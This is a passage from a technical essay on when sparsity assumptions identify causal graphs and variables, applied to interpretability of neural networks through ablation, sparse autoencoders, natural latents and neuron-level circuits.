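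This independence depends on the coins being fair. If the second coin lands heads 60% of the time, the lamp is on 40% of the time when the first coin lands heads and 60% of the time when the first lands tails. In practice, exclusive-or relationships are more likely to produce weak correlations than none.

### Choosing the graph with the fewest arrows

If causal faithfulness is too strong, one response is to assume only that the true graph is the sparsest one that fits. Forster and colleagues defend a preference of this kind under the name "frugality". Raskutti and Uhler (2013), in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, turned the idea into an algorithm:

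1. Put the variables in some order.
2. Draw an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given everything else that comes before the later one.
3. Count the arrows.
4. Repeat for every possible order, and keep the graphs with the fewest arrows.

The algorithm finds the true graph, or one that implies the same independences, exactly when every other graph that satisfies the Markov condition has more arrows than the true one. Raskutti and Uhler call this condition the sparsest Markov representation assumption. They prove that it holds whenever causal faithfulness does, and in some cases where causal faithfulness fails.

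An example with four variables shows what the weaker assumption gains:

X₂ = 0.5X₁ + noise

X₃ = X₂ + noise

X₄ = X₁ + X₃ + noise

The true graph has four arrows. When every noise term has variance 1, X₁ and X₂ happen to be independent given X₄, so a method that deletes links one at a time would remove the real arrow from X₁ to X₂. An ordering such as X₁, X₄, X₂, X₃ also drops that arrow, but adds two false ones, between X₁ and X₃ and between X₂ and X₄. The resulting graph has five arrows, so a search for the graph with the fewest arrows keeps the true one.

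In the exercise example, ordering the variables as exercise, weight, food drops an arrow and adds none, so the search returns the wrong graph with no sign of error. Weinberger's 2023 paper lists frugality among the principles that give the wrong answer for a cancelling triangle. Raskutti and Uhler prove that if no effects cancel within triangles, and any two variables joined by a single open route are dependent, then the true graph is always among those the search returns. Under these conditions, any failure appears as a tie between graphs that imply different independences.

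The two coins and the lamp produce a tie of this sort. Any of the three variables can come last in the order, with arrows from the other two, so the search finds two arrows but can't tell which variable is the effect. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020), which studies joint effects, works through a four-variable graph in which the search finds a correct order. One wrong order needs one extra arrow, and another needs two. It is an open question whether the search always finds a correct order in larger graphs.

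Preferring few arrows offers the least protection in the densest systems. Suppose that every variable is linked to every other, but some pair happens to be independent given a set of other variables. If the order starts with that set, followed by the pair and then everything else, the search drops the arrow between the pair. It can't add a false arrow elsewhere, because every pair really is linked. A single accidental independence is therefore enough to make the search return too few arrows, so for a fully connected graph the weaker assumption is as strong as causal faithfulness.

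Raskutti and Uhler's simulations fit this pattern. They drew 1,000 or 10,000 observations from random graphs of up to eight variables, with no coefficient smaller than 0.25. Their search recovered the right set of links more often than four other methods, except when every variable was linked to every other. In that case, a method that tends to add too many arrows did better. The search is slow because it tries every order of the variables, and eight variables have 40,320 orders while twenty have more than two quintillion.

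The search therefore assumes that the true graph is sparse only relative to its rivals. It may have many edges, as long as every rival graph has more.

### Removing parts from a network

Interpretability researchers often test whether part of a network matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or an average value and seeing what changes. Since ablation is an intervention, hidden common causes can't produce a false result as they can in survey data. But ablation, like knocking out a gene, measures a total effect, which can be zero when effects along different paths cancel.

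Suppose that part A of a network normally contributes 3 units to the score of the right answer. A later part, B, makes up any shortfall:

B = 3 − A

score = A + B

Suppose a model computes a score by adding the outputs of two components, A and B. On ordinary inputs, A outputs 3 and B outputs 0, so the score is 3. If we remove A, B's output rises to 3 and the score doesn't change. Removing only B doesn't change the score either, but removing both reduces it to zero. Ablating one component at a time would suggest that neither matters, although A produces the whole score on ordinary inputs. Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair or the Hydra effect.

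The graph is the same triangle as in the exercise example. A affects the score directly with a coefficient of 1, and through B with a coefficient of −1. In a less extreme case, B might make up only 80% of the shortfall. The measured effect of ablating A would be 0.6 units instead of 3, and a researcher who kept only the parts with an effect above 1 would leave A out.

The measure-zero defence is weak here because training rewards a network for correct output, and so may favour later parts that correct earlier errors, much as evolution favoured well-matched pumps in the slugs. Kennaway points out that in some regulated systems, a variable's failure to respond to an experiment is a sign of a causal connection. An ablation that changes nothing is similarly ambiguous, since the part may be idle or another part may be compensating for it.

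Researchers who study networks have two advantages over economists. They know the order of the computation, so they can't mistake an effect in a later layer for a cause in an earlier one. They can also hold any activation fixed. If part B is normally zero but compensates when part A is removed, they can remove A while holding B at zero. The score then falls from 3 to 0, which shows A's direct effect. But they have to know which part to hold fixed. Removing parts in pairs would also reveal the compensation, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and the backup may be spread over more than one part.

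A preference for sparse explanations can turn this ambiguity into a mistake. Suppose a procedure tries removing each part in turn and leaves it out if the score doesn't change. If it tries A first, the score stays at 3, so it leaves A out. B is now essential, so the procedure keeps it. The resulting explanation reproduces the score exactly with one part instead of two, but that part is inactive on every ordinary input.

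## How sparsity depends on the choice of variables

A search for the graph with the fewest arrows starts from a chosen list of variables. In the gas grill example, dropping one variable raised the number of direct causes of the flame from two to three. Larger changes to the list can make a sparse system look dense, or a dense one look sparse, even though the system itself stays the same. The claim that the world is sparse is therefore incomplete without a choice of variables.

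### Three systems, each described twice

Suppose ten economic indicators rise and fall together, and every pair is equally correlated. Their first principal component is their sum (divided by √10 to keep the scale). Let next month's output depend on that component alone:

output = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)/√10 + noise

Output depends on only one predictor if we use the ten principal components, but on all ten if we use the indicators, each with a coefficient of about 0.32. Giannone and colleagues use a model of this kind to explain why they tested for sparsity only in the original predictors. Their dense economic forecasts could still be sparse in some other set of variables.

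Suppose ten symptoms share a single cause, an infection H, so that each symptom is H plus its own independent noise, and H and each noise term have variance 1. If H is included as a variable, the causal graph has ten arrows, one from H to each symptom. If H is left out, any two symptoms have a correlation of 0.5. Holding k of the other symptoms fixed reduces this to 1/(k + 2), which is still 0.1 when all eight others are fixed. No pair becomes independent, so a causal graph of the ten symptoms alone must have an arrow between every pair, 45 in all.

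Those 45 arrows wrongly imply that symptoms cause one another. An ancestral graph, a type of diagram for systems with hidden causes, avoids this error by using a double-headed arrow to connect two variables that share a hidden cause. But it still needs 45 arrows here, so it is no sparser.

Recording a system less often can also add links, as it did for the grid of cells in an earlier section. A row of points along a metal bar is a smaller example. At each step, a point's new temperature is the average of its own temperature and its two neighbours' temperatures one step earlier, so it has three inputs. If we record the temperatures only every fifth step, each one depends on 11 earlier values. The nearest five points, including the point itself, have 83% of the total weight, and the furthest two have 0.4% each. A method that ignores small coefficients would find fewer than 11 inputs, but probably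 still more than three.

Infrequent recording also creates links between values recorded at the same time. A random disturbance just after one recording can spread four places in each direction before the next, so it can reach two points eight places apart, which will then seem to affect each other instantly.

### A repair for hidden causes

The 45 links between the symptoms follow a simple pattern, which a sparse-plus-low-rank model can exploit. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, work with the inverse of the covariance matrix. For normally distributed variables, an entry of this inverse is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given all the others in the matrix. When some variables are hidden, the inverse for the observed ones has two parts:

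observed inverse = S − L

S contains the links that remain once the hidden causes are known, and L is the effect of leaving those causes out. For the symptoms, S has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all 100 entries of L are 1/11. This L has rank one, so a single hidden cause can account for it. The method fits S and L to the data together, with penalties that favour a sparse S and a low-rank L.

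Separating direct links from hidden causes can go wrong in two ways. A dense cluster of direct links among observed variables may look like the effect of a hidden cause, and a hidden cause that affects only two observed variables looks just like a direct link between them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore assume that each observed variable has few direct links and that each hidden cause affects many observed variables. With enough data, their method then recovers the pattern of direct links and the number of hidden causes.

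It does not recover the hidden causes themselves. If the causes are wealth and education, any two different mixtures of them fit equally well, so the problem of rotation remains even after the problem of hidden causes is solved.

### Choosing the variables after seeing the data

Giannone and colleagues point out that once we have a model, we can always rotate its variables to make it sparse. If an outcome depends on a hundred predictors, we can use the model's weights to sum them into one new variable, and the outcome then depends on that variable alone. They conclude that asking whether a model is sparse makes sense only for variables chosen without reference to the outcome or the data.

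An SAE doesn't meet this requirement. Training fits its directions to the activations, partly to lower the sparsity penalty. A low L0 is therefore weak evidence that the network's own features are sparse.

A large enough dictionary can give a sparse representation of data that have no sparse structure. Suppose an activation vector has two entries and is equally likely to point in any direction. If the dictionary has two directions at right angles and activations can be negative, nearly every vector needs both. If the dictionary instead has 60 directions spaced six degrees apart, every vector is within three degrees of one of them, so a single latent can reconstruct it with a squared error of at most 0.3% of its squared length. L0, the number of active latents, falls from two to one.

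This is much harder in many dimensions. With 512-entry vectors and 131,072 random directions, the sizes used in Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary, the best single direction would capture only about 4% of the squared length of a typical random vector. The same dictionary also has to work for every input, whereas the weighted sum above has to work for only one outcome. Accurate reconstruction of a high-dimensional layer with a low L0 is therefore evidence of some structure, particularly if random baselines do worse, but it does not establish that the latents are the variables behind that structure.

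### When sparse codes fix the dictionary

The freedom to choose variables would matter less if only one choice gave a sparse description. Suppose the two-entry activations come from two features that never occur together, so every vector lies on one of two lines. Then only one pair of directions describes every vector with a single active latent. If we turn both directions by one degree, nearly every vector needs two active latents.

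One result from classical dictionary learning gives a precise condition under which a code is unique when the dictionary is already known. The condition depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different codes with at most m active latents each (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025).

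The toy dictionary from the first section has a spark of 3, so codes with one active latent are unique. Codes with two need not be, which is why (3, 4) had two exact codes.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so researchers usually compute its coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. A standard bound guarantees that a code is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active latents. With 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, μ is at least 0.044 however we arrange them, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most 11 active latents. Codes with more may still be unique.

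Identifying the dictionary itself requires further assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a theorem that assumes nearly orthogonal feature directions, a limit on how many features each input contains, and at least as many inputs as features. The number of features can be unknown, and the theorem identifies the smallest set that fits.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes two more results about SAEs. Tang and colleagues show that when the data is sparse enough, only the true features minimise an approximate version of the loss. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs recover the true features under extreme sparsity if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. This condition is restrictive, because at most 1,024 directions in 512 dimensions can satisfy it.

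Language models may not meet these conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that high coherence is probably unavoidable in their activations, partly because their features are correlated. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that little is known about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that give unique codes, and suggests that the usual encoder is too simple to find the codes the theory describes.

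One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the language model together with the SAE while forcing the dictionary's directions to be nearly orthogonal. This can make the codes unique, but it changes the network to fit the assumption, so we can't use it to learn whether the original network satisfied that assumption.

### When sparse arrows fix the variables

The dictionary theorems rely on occurrence sparsity. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, start from edge sparsity instead. In their example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball, and we also have a record of the commands to the robot's wheels. We want to recover the three positions, which they call factors, from the images:

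image at time t = f(factors at time t) + noise

The function f is unknown but smooth and reversible. Each factor can depend on factors at earlier times and on actions such as the wheel commands, but not on other factors at the same time.

These assumptions alone don't identify the factors. For a small version of one of their counterexamples, let A and B be the temperatures of two rooms that exchange heat, with a heater in room A:

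next A = 0.5A + 0.3B + heater + noise

next B = 0.3A + 0.5B + noise

We can also describe the rooms by S = (A + B)/√2 and D = (A − B)/√2:

next S = 0.8S + 0.71 × heater + noise

next D = 0.2D + 0.71 × heater + noise

If the noise is normal, independent and equally large in both rooms, the two descriptions fit any observations equally well. The description using A and B has four arrows between temperatures and one from the heater, while the one using S and D has two of each. Which description is sparser therefore depends on which arrows we count. A penalty on arrows between temperatures favours S and D, whereas a penalty on arrows from the heater favours A and B.

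Lachapelle and colleagues rule out the misleading case by assuming "sufficient influence". For links over time, this means roughly that the effects of earlier factors on later ones must vary enough with circumstances. In the two rooms, the effects are always 0.5 and 0.3, so a single rotation can simplify them in all circumstances.

Suppose this assumption holds, the learned model fits the data perfectly, and its graph has no more arrows than the true one. Then the learned graph is the true graph, up to relabelling. The factors may still be partly mixed, but the true graph determines which ones:

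- *Actions.* If the wheel commands affect only the robot, the method recovers the robot's position, but its versions of the tree's and the ball's positions may each be a mixture of all three. Three actions that each affect a different pair of objects would be enough to separate them all.
- *Links over time.* Suppose each object's position depends on its own past, the tree affects the robot and the ball, and the robot affects the ball. The method then recovers all three positions without using any actions. If the robot also starts to follow the ball, so that the two affect each other, the method recovers only the tree's position, and the other two may stay mixed.

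In general, links over time identify every factor if each factor depends on its own past and no two factors directly affect each other in both directions. A graph that meets this condition can still be fairly dense. With ten factors, it can have up to 55 of the 100 possible arrows.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with ten factors and random graphs. They gave the method the true number of arrows, which a researcher usually wouldn't know. The table gives the results for ten actions. The score is the average correlation between the true factors and their learned counterparts, where 1 means perfect recovery.

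| Chance of each arrow | Score without a limit on arrows | Score with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

As expected, the limit on arrows did not help in the densest graphs. But recovery was also poor in the sparsest ones, where no action affected about a third of the factors. With links over time, each factor always depended on its own past, and the sparsest graphs gave the best results. The scores were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.82 when each remaining arrow had a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of being present.

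In a separate test on graphs for which the theory predicts only partial recovery, the learned factors were mixed almost exactly as predicted when the limit on arrows was suitable. When data with links over time violated the sufficient-influence assumption, limiting the arrows did not improve recovery.

The method can also fail if recordings are too infrequent. Lachapelle and colleagues defend the assumption that there are no simultaneous effects by noting that no influence travels faster than light, but they accept that slow sampling can create simultaneous dependencies strong enough to make the model wrong, as in the metal bar example.

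### What changes between environments can identify

In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) address an easier problem. They assume we already know the right variables and which ones are linked, and they use changes between environments to find the direction of each link.

For each candidate graph, Perry and colleagues count how many mechanisms differ between each pair of environments, then choose the graph with the lowest total. In the icy road example, gritting changed one factor in the causal order and three in the backward order, so this method prefers the causal order. They prove that the true graph never has a higher total than any other candidate, assuming causal faithfulness and that any hidden common causes stay fixed within each environment.

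A rival graph can still tie with the true one. Suppose each mechanism has probability ρ of differing between any two environments. With an even number n of environments, the probability that the true graph wins outright is at least

1 − M × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2)

where M is the number of graphs that imply the same independences. The icy road has three, since frost could cause ice and then accidents, accidents could cause ice and then frost, or ice could cause both of the others. With 40 environments, the bound is 99% if ρ is 0.5, but only about 54% if ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. The guarantee is therefore strongest when half the mechanisms differ, which is not very sparse. If changes are too rare, most pairs of environments are the same and provide no evidence.

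How sparse the changes look also depends on how we group the environments. If a different mechanism changes each time, any two environments may differ in only a few mechanisms, but pooling them all makes every mechanism look variable. In simulations with perfect statistical tests, comparing environments in pairs recovered the whole causal graph once there were enough environments. A method that pooled the data found no more edge directions than it could have from a single environment.

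Perry and colleagues also applied their method to measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. It recovered most of the accepted causal directions. The exceptions were links that may be part of feedback loops or whose direction researchers dispute.

They suggest that how many mechanisms change depends on the level of description. The microscopic laws of physics don't change at all, whereas in a very simplified model every mechanism may change because the model leaves so much out. They expect sparse changes somewhere in between. This could help in choosing variables, although they acknowledge that sparsity is hard to verify in practice.

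### A test on living cells

Gene-perturbation experiments let researchers try these ideas on real interventions. In *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022) assume that each perturbation affects only a few hidden biological processes and try to recover those processes from gene activity.

Lopez and colleagues began with simulated cells with 15 processes and 100 perturbations. All the methods they compared recovered the processes well up to a linear mixture. The methods without a sparsity assumption, including one that used the perturbation labels, separated the processes badly, with average correlations of 0.46 to 0.48 between true and learned processes. A sparse method based on an earlier version of Lachapelle and colleagues' theory reached 0.72, and Lopez and colleagues' own sparse method did better still.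 The sparsity assumption therefore resolved the ambiguity of rotation, as the theory predicts.

Nobody knows the true processes in real cells, so Lopez and colleagues tested how well each model could adapt to perturbations it had not seen. In a screen of about 105,000 cells, they held out the 30 perturbations with the largest effects. Their sparse model had an error score of 775.3, compared with 776.3 for the best model without a sparsity assumption. The difference is about 0.1%, but it is larger than the variation between training runs. On part of the larger 2022 screen described earlier, they held out one biological pathway at a time, and the sparse model did best in most cases. These results suggest that the sparse model predicts better, but they are only indirect evidence that it found the true processes.

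Lopez and colleagues note that a perturbation may directly affect only a few processes and then spread to others through feedback. Many experiments measure cells hours or days later, when the effects may no longer be sparse. Lopez and colleagues also found that the sparsity assumption helped less when perturbations were weak or affected only a few processes. Lachapelle and colleagues cite later work by Lei and colleagues on synthetic video, in which a model with sparse mechanisms also adapted faster to new interventions.

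### Which of these assumptions SAE training meets

Standard SAE training doesn't use interventions, environment labels or time order. Tokens come in an order, and researchers can intervene on a network, but the loss uses neither source of information.

| Result | What it identifies | What it needs besides sparsity | Does standard SAE training provide this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary theorems | Feature directions | Enough inputs, and directions that are not too similar | Inputs yes, directions uncertain |
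| Lachapelle and colleagues | Hidden variables and their arrows | Actions or time order, and no more factors than observed dimensions | No |
| Perry and colleagues | Directions of arrows | Known variables and several environments | No |

Therefore, only the dictionary theorems could show that SAE latents are the true features. But these theorems assume occurrence sparsity, which is the claim about the world that link 1 was supposed to establish. They show that an SAE could find the features if the features were sparse enough, but they aren't evidence that the features are sparse enough.

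### Natural latents

Sparsity is not the only principle for choosing variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which hidden variables one person can be sure of translating into another person's model of the same data. (They use "latent" for any hidden variable, not for a unit of an SAE.)

They divide the observations into two or more parts. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

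- *Mediation*: once we know the variable, the parts are independent of one another.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the variable from any one part alone.

The main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If we know the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas are approximately independent. We can also estimate the temperature very accurately from either chunk alone.

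Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. If we can read the temperature off either chunk, the two chunks share that information, so anything that accounts for all the dependence between them must contain it. So if two people make the same predictions and each has a natural latent for the same parts, each person's latent determines the other's.

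Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Someone else could use the complete state of the first chunk as their hidden variable, since this trivially satisfies mediation. We can then be sure of expressing our variable in terms of theirs only if the first chunk alone determines ours. The same argument applies to the second chunk.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always agree, so knowing the answer for one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

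The infection behind the ten symptoms satisfies mediation but not redundancy. If we split the symptoms into two groups of five, each group leaves a sixth of the infection's variance unexplained. With 1,000 symptoms in two groups of 500, each group leaves only 0.2% unexplained, and the infection is nearly a natural latent. A hidden cause is therefore easier to identify when it affects many observed variables, much as Chandrasekaran and colleagues found for their method.

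Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined exactly from each part of the observations, and the parts are independent given that quantity. The theorem also assumes that the two people agree on how to divide the observations into parts, so it still depends on a choice of variables. For example, if each part is a single roll of a die, no part gives much information about the die's bias, but if the parts are two batches of 500 rolls, each gives a good estimate.

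*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the broader natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same concepts. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* also doubts it, arguing that the pressures towards shared concepts depend on the observer and the scale. On this view, AI systems may converge because they learn from data that people collected with human instruments and theories. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that their variables reflect the structure of the world itself.

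## Whether a trained network inherits the world's sparsity

Link 2 is the claim that a trained network represents the world's own variables and, if the argument starts from edge sparsity, also computes each one from its direct causes. Bricken and colleagues' neuron for "A or B" is evidence against this, but that network had only one neuron and one task. A network that has to do well in many circumstances may have less freedom to represent other variables instead.

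### Causal models from good decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem to this effect. An agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect its surroundings, and its score depends on how well the decision fits them. This describes forecasting and image classification, but not driving a car. We then intervene on the surroundings, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and tell the agent what we did. Suppose the agent decides as well as possible after every such intervention, including random mixtures of them. Then, except in finely tuned cases, we can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its score from its decisions alone.

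The icy road example from an earlier section gives a simple version of the proof. A forecaster bets on whether there will be ice and scores 1 for a correct bet and 0 otherwise. Ice forms on 80% of frosty nights. Suppose we clear the road of ice with probability q, and otherwise ensure frost. The chance of ice is then 0.8 × (1 − q), so the best bet switches from "ice" to "no ice" when q passes 0.375. From the switching point alone, we can calculate that the chance of ice given frost is 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 0.8. Richens and Everitt's algorithm similarly looks for the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes.

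Real agents are not perfect. If the forecaster's expected score can fall short of the best possible by up to 0.1, the switch may come anywhere from q = 0.31 to q = 0.44, and our estimate may fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that a small shortfall causes a proportionately small error in the probabilities, but they note that the recovered graph may leave out weak arrows. The causal model we recover from a good but imperfect agent can therefore be sparser than the world.

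The theorem strengthens link 2 in one respect. If a network has to predict the kitchen's carbon dioxide correctly even when somebody changes the burner, fits a pressure cooker or uses a smaller potato, it can no longer skip the variables in between. But this condition is very demanding, and ordinary training on text doesn't enforce it.

The theorem also concerns only an agent's decisions. An enormous lookup table with the right answer for every intervention would satisfy it. We could reconstruct the causal graph from the table's answers, but the table would have no internal variable for frost and no step that computes ice from frost. We have to look inside networks to find out whether they have such variables.

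### Beliefs about hidden processes

Researchers can test this most cleanly with artificial data, because they know the true variables. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences produced by five independent hidden processes, each described by three numbers. To predict well, a transformer has to track what the sequence so far implies about these processes. It could use one joint description, which takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, or a separate description of each process, which takes 15 in total.

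The trained networks used separate descriptions. Before training, the activations needed about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of their variance. Early in training, this number fell below what even the separate descriptions required. Training also gave each process its own set of directions, at right angles to those of the others. The result held in networks with up to 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint description.

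This is good evidence for link 2, at least in small networks and an artificial world. But it concerns missing arrows, not occurrence sparsity, because all five processes are active at every token, like the six quantities in the kitchen.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to hidden agents that influence one another. In one set-up with two agents, a linear formula applied to the trained network's final-layer activations accounted for at least 99.8% of the variance in the correct beliefs about each agent. Interventions on these beliefs confirmed that the trained network used them. But the same kind of formula had already accounted for at least 83% of the variance before training, because random weights still pass on a good deal of information about the input, and a linear formula can pick it out.

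### Features of the activations and features of the model

The 83% figure illustrates a general objection to link 2. Activations are functions of the input, so they carry over patterns in the data whether or not the network uses them. We can call the patterns that help to describe the activations *features of the activations*, and the quantities that the network's computations act on *features of the model*. An SAE trained on one layer's activations finds features of the activations and may miss features of the model.

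For example, suppose a network receives people's heights and weights and adds a separate contribution from each. Height and weight are closely related in the data, so the activations lie near a curve. An SAE could give each stretch of this curve its own latent, such as "tall and heavy". These latents would be sparse, easy to name, and describe a real regularity in the world, but the network computes the contributions of height and weight independently.

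Suppose ten neurons work together to approximate the square of a number, and only one weighted sum of their activations reaches the next layer. That sum is the model's feature, but nothing in the ten activations distinguishes it from other weighted sums. To identify it, we would have to look at the outgoing weights, which is easy with ten neurons and much harder in a layer where thousands of such groups overlap.

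A third example involves features that don't fit into any single dictionary. A language model has directions for 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space. The same space has 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness, so each animal is also a combination of attributes. Some circuits (groups of connected parts that do one job) read the animal directions, for example to recall facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal may trigger allergies.

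Either set of directions can rebuild the activations alone. Adding both together would count everything twice, so a dictionary that contains both has to use each at about half strength. The number of connections in our explanation then depends on the dictionary:

| Dictionary | Circuit that reads "elephant" | Circuit that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 connection | up to 1,000 |
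| 50 attributes | up to 50 | 1 connection |
| Both, at half strength | up to 51 | up to 1,001 |

Each circuit reads only one quantity, but no row makes both circuits simple. A sparsity penalty on latents favours the first row, because one active animal latent incurs a smaller penalty than dozens of active attribute latents. This would be true even if most of the network's circuits used attributes.

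Some circuits in such a network treat the elephant direction as a unit, and describing each of them with 50 attributes makes them hard to recognise. This answers the objection that the network has no real concept of an elephant. According to that objection, if "elephant" is only shorthand for large, grey and so on, the attributes are the basic units, and the network can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with all the same attributes. The network can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. The two typically overlap by only about 1/√50, or 0.14, so circuits that read "elephant" still work.

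Another reply is about what happens if further training teaches the network a new attribute, such as the Scrabble score of each animal's name. Old circuits would still read the old combination of attributes, while new ones might read a combination that includes the score. A tool that labelled both combinations "elephant" would hide the difference. The example's defenders accept this but point out that directions can shift during further training in any network.

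A third suggestion is to describe each input with whichever units are simplest, such as "rabbit, and slightly cuter than usual". This would work if a method could find the right units for each input, possibly by decomposing the weights instead of the activations. Nobody has shown that real networks are commonly built like the example, but it still means that dense connections between latents could come from the dictionary rather than the network.

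### Measuring connections between latents

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to choose the dictionary partly by its connections. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The method trains one SAE on the MLP's inputs and another on its outputs at the same time. The Jacobian is a table whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes as input latent j changes. The loss is

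‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where x is the MLP's input, y is its output, and the first two terms are averaged over the entries of each vector. Both SAEs use TopK, so no separate penalty on latent activations is needed. With k = 32, a token has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 non-zero entries in the table, and the penalty pushes most of these towards zero.

The Jacobian measures the effect of very small changes, so a near-zero entry doesn't rule out a big effect from a larger change. To test larger changes, the researchers subtracted 1 from input latents whose median activation was 2.5. The Jacobian correctly predicted the size of the effect on the output latent in 97.7% of cases.

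In Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, the extra penalty made large entries far rarer and reconstruction slightly worse. The drop in large entries is unsurprising, because the method trains for it. A comparison with a copy of the model whose weights had been reset to random values is more informative. With the penalty, large entries were rarer in the trained model than in the random copy, and the penalty removed a larger share of them in the trained model. With ordinary SAEs, the trained model had only somewhat fewer large entries than the random copy.

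However, this comparison counted entries above fixed thresholds, so it depends on scale. A commenter on the post that announced the method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, pointed out that training might simply make the MLP's outputs smaller. Entries of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02 all exceed a threshold of 0.01. If they all shrink tenfold, only the first still does, although the pattern of connections is the same.

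The researchers had checked for this when they compared Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones. Measures dominated by the largest entries stayed roughly constant while the sum of all entries fell, as we would expect if only the small entries were disappearing. They did not report this check for the trained and random models, and they agreed in their reply to the commenter that more data on that comparison would be useful. The evidence that training makes connections sparser is therefore promising but incomplete.

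### Counting neurons

Using neurons as the variables avoids the problem of choosing variables after seeing the data. The architecture defines the neurons before anyone analyses the network, although training still shapes what they respond to.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE latents on subject–verb agreement. They looked for the neurons or latents that make Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked them by estimated importance, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values. Explanation fidelity was 1 if the gap between the two verb forms' scores matched the full model's, and 0 if it was no better than when all the neurons or latents were set to their averages.

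Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, partly because they used the MLP's outputs, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating importance then made them roughly as sparse as the SAE circuits, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect fidelity. Removing those neurons destroyed almost all of the model's ability to choose the right form.

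The neurons already had sparse circuits, so it is harder to credit the SAE's penalty with discovering them. But the 200-neuron circuit covers only the choice between singular and plural in short, similar sentences. Setting the other neurons to their averages preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next, so the circuit doesn't account for everything the model does to produce a verb.

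*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a different test, which covers all the work that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, does on ordinary text. For each token, the researchers kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the selected experts and set the others to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in a layer's selected experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Such a small increase was not guaranteed, because if activations followed a normal distribution, the strongest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the total squared activation.

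Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than any other. They used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, and a second model used each description to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Predictions of the activation at each token were less exact. Replacing a neuron's real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had the largest effect on the model.

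inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

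| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the largest model is sparser than the smallest by share but not by number. The number probably matters more to someone who has to read the explanation, and 286,000 neurons for one token is a lot. The comparison may exaggerate the increase in number, because larger models usually start with a lower loss, so the permitted 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms.

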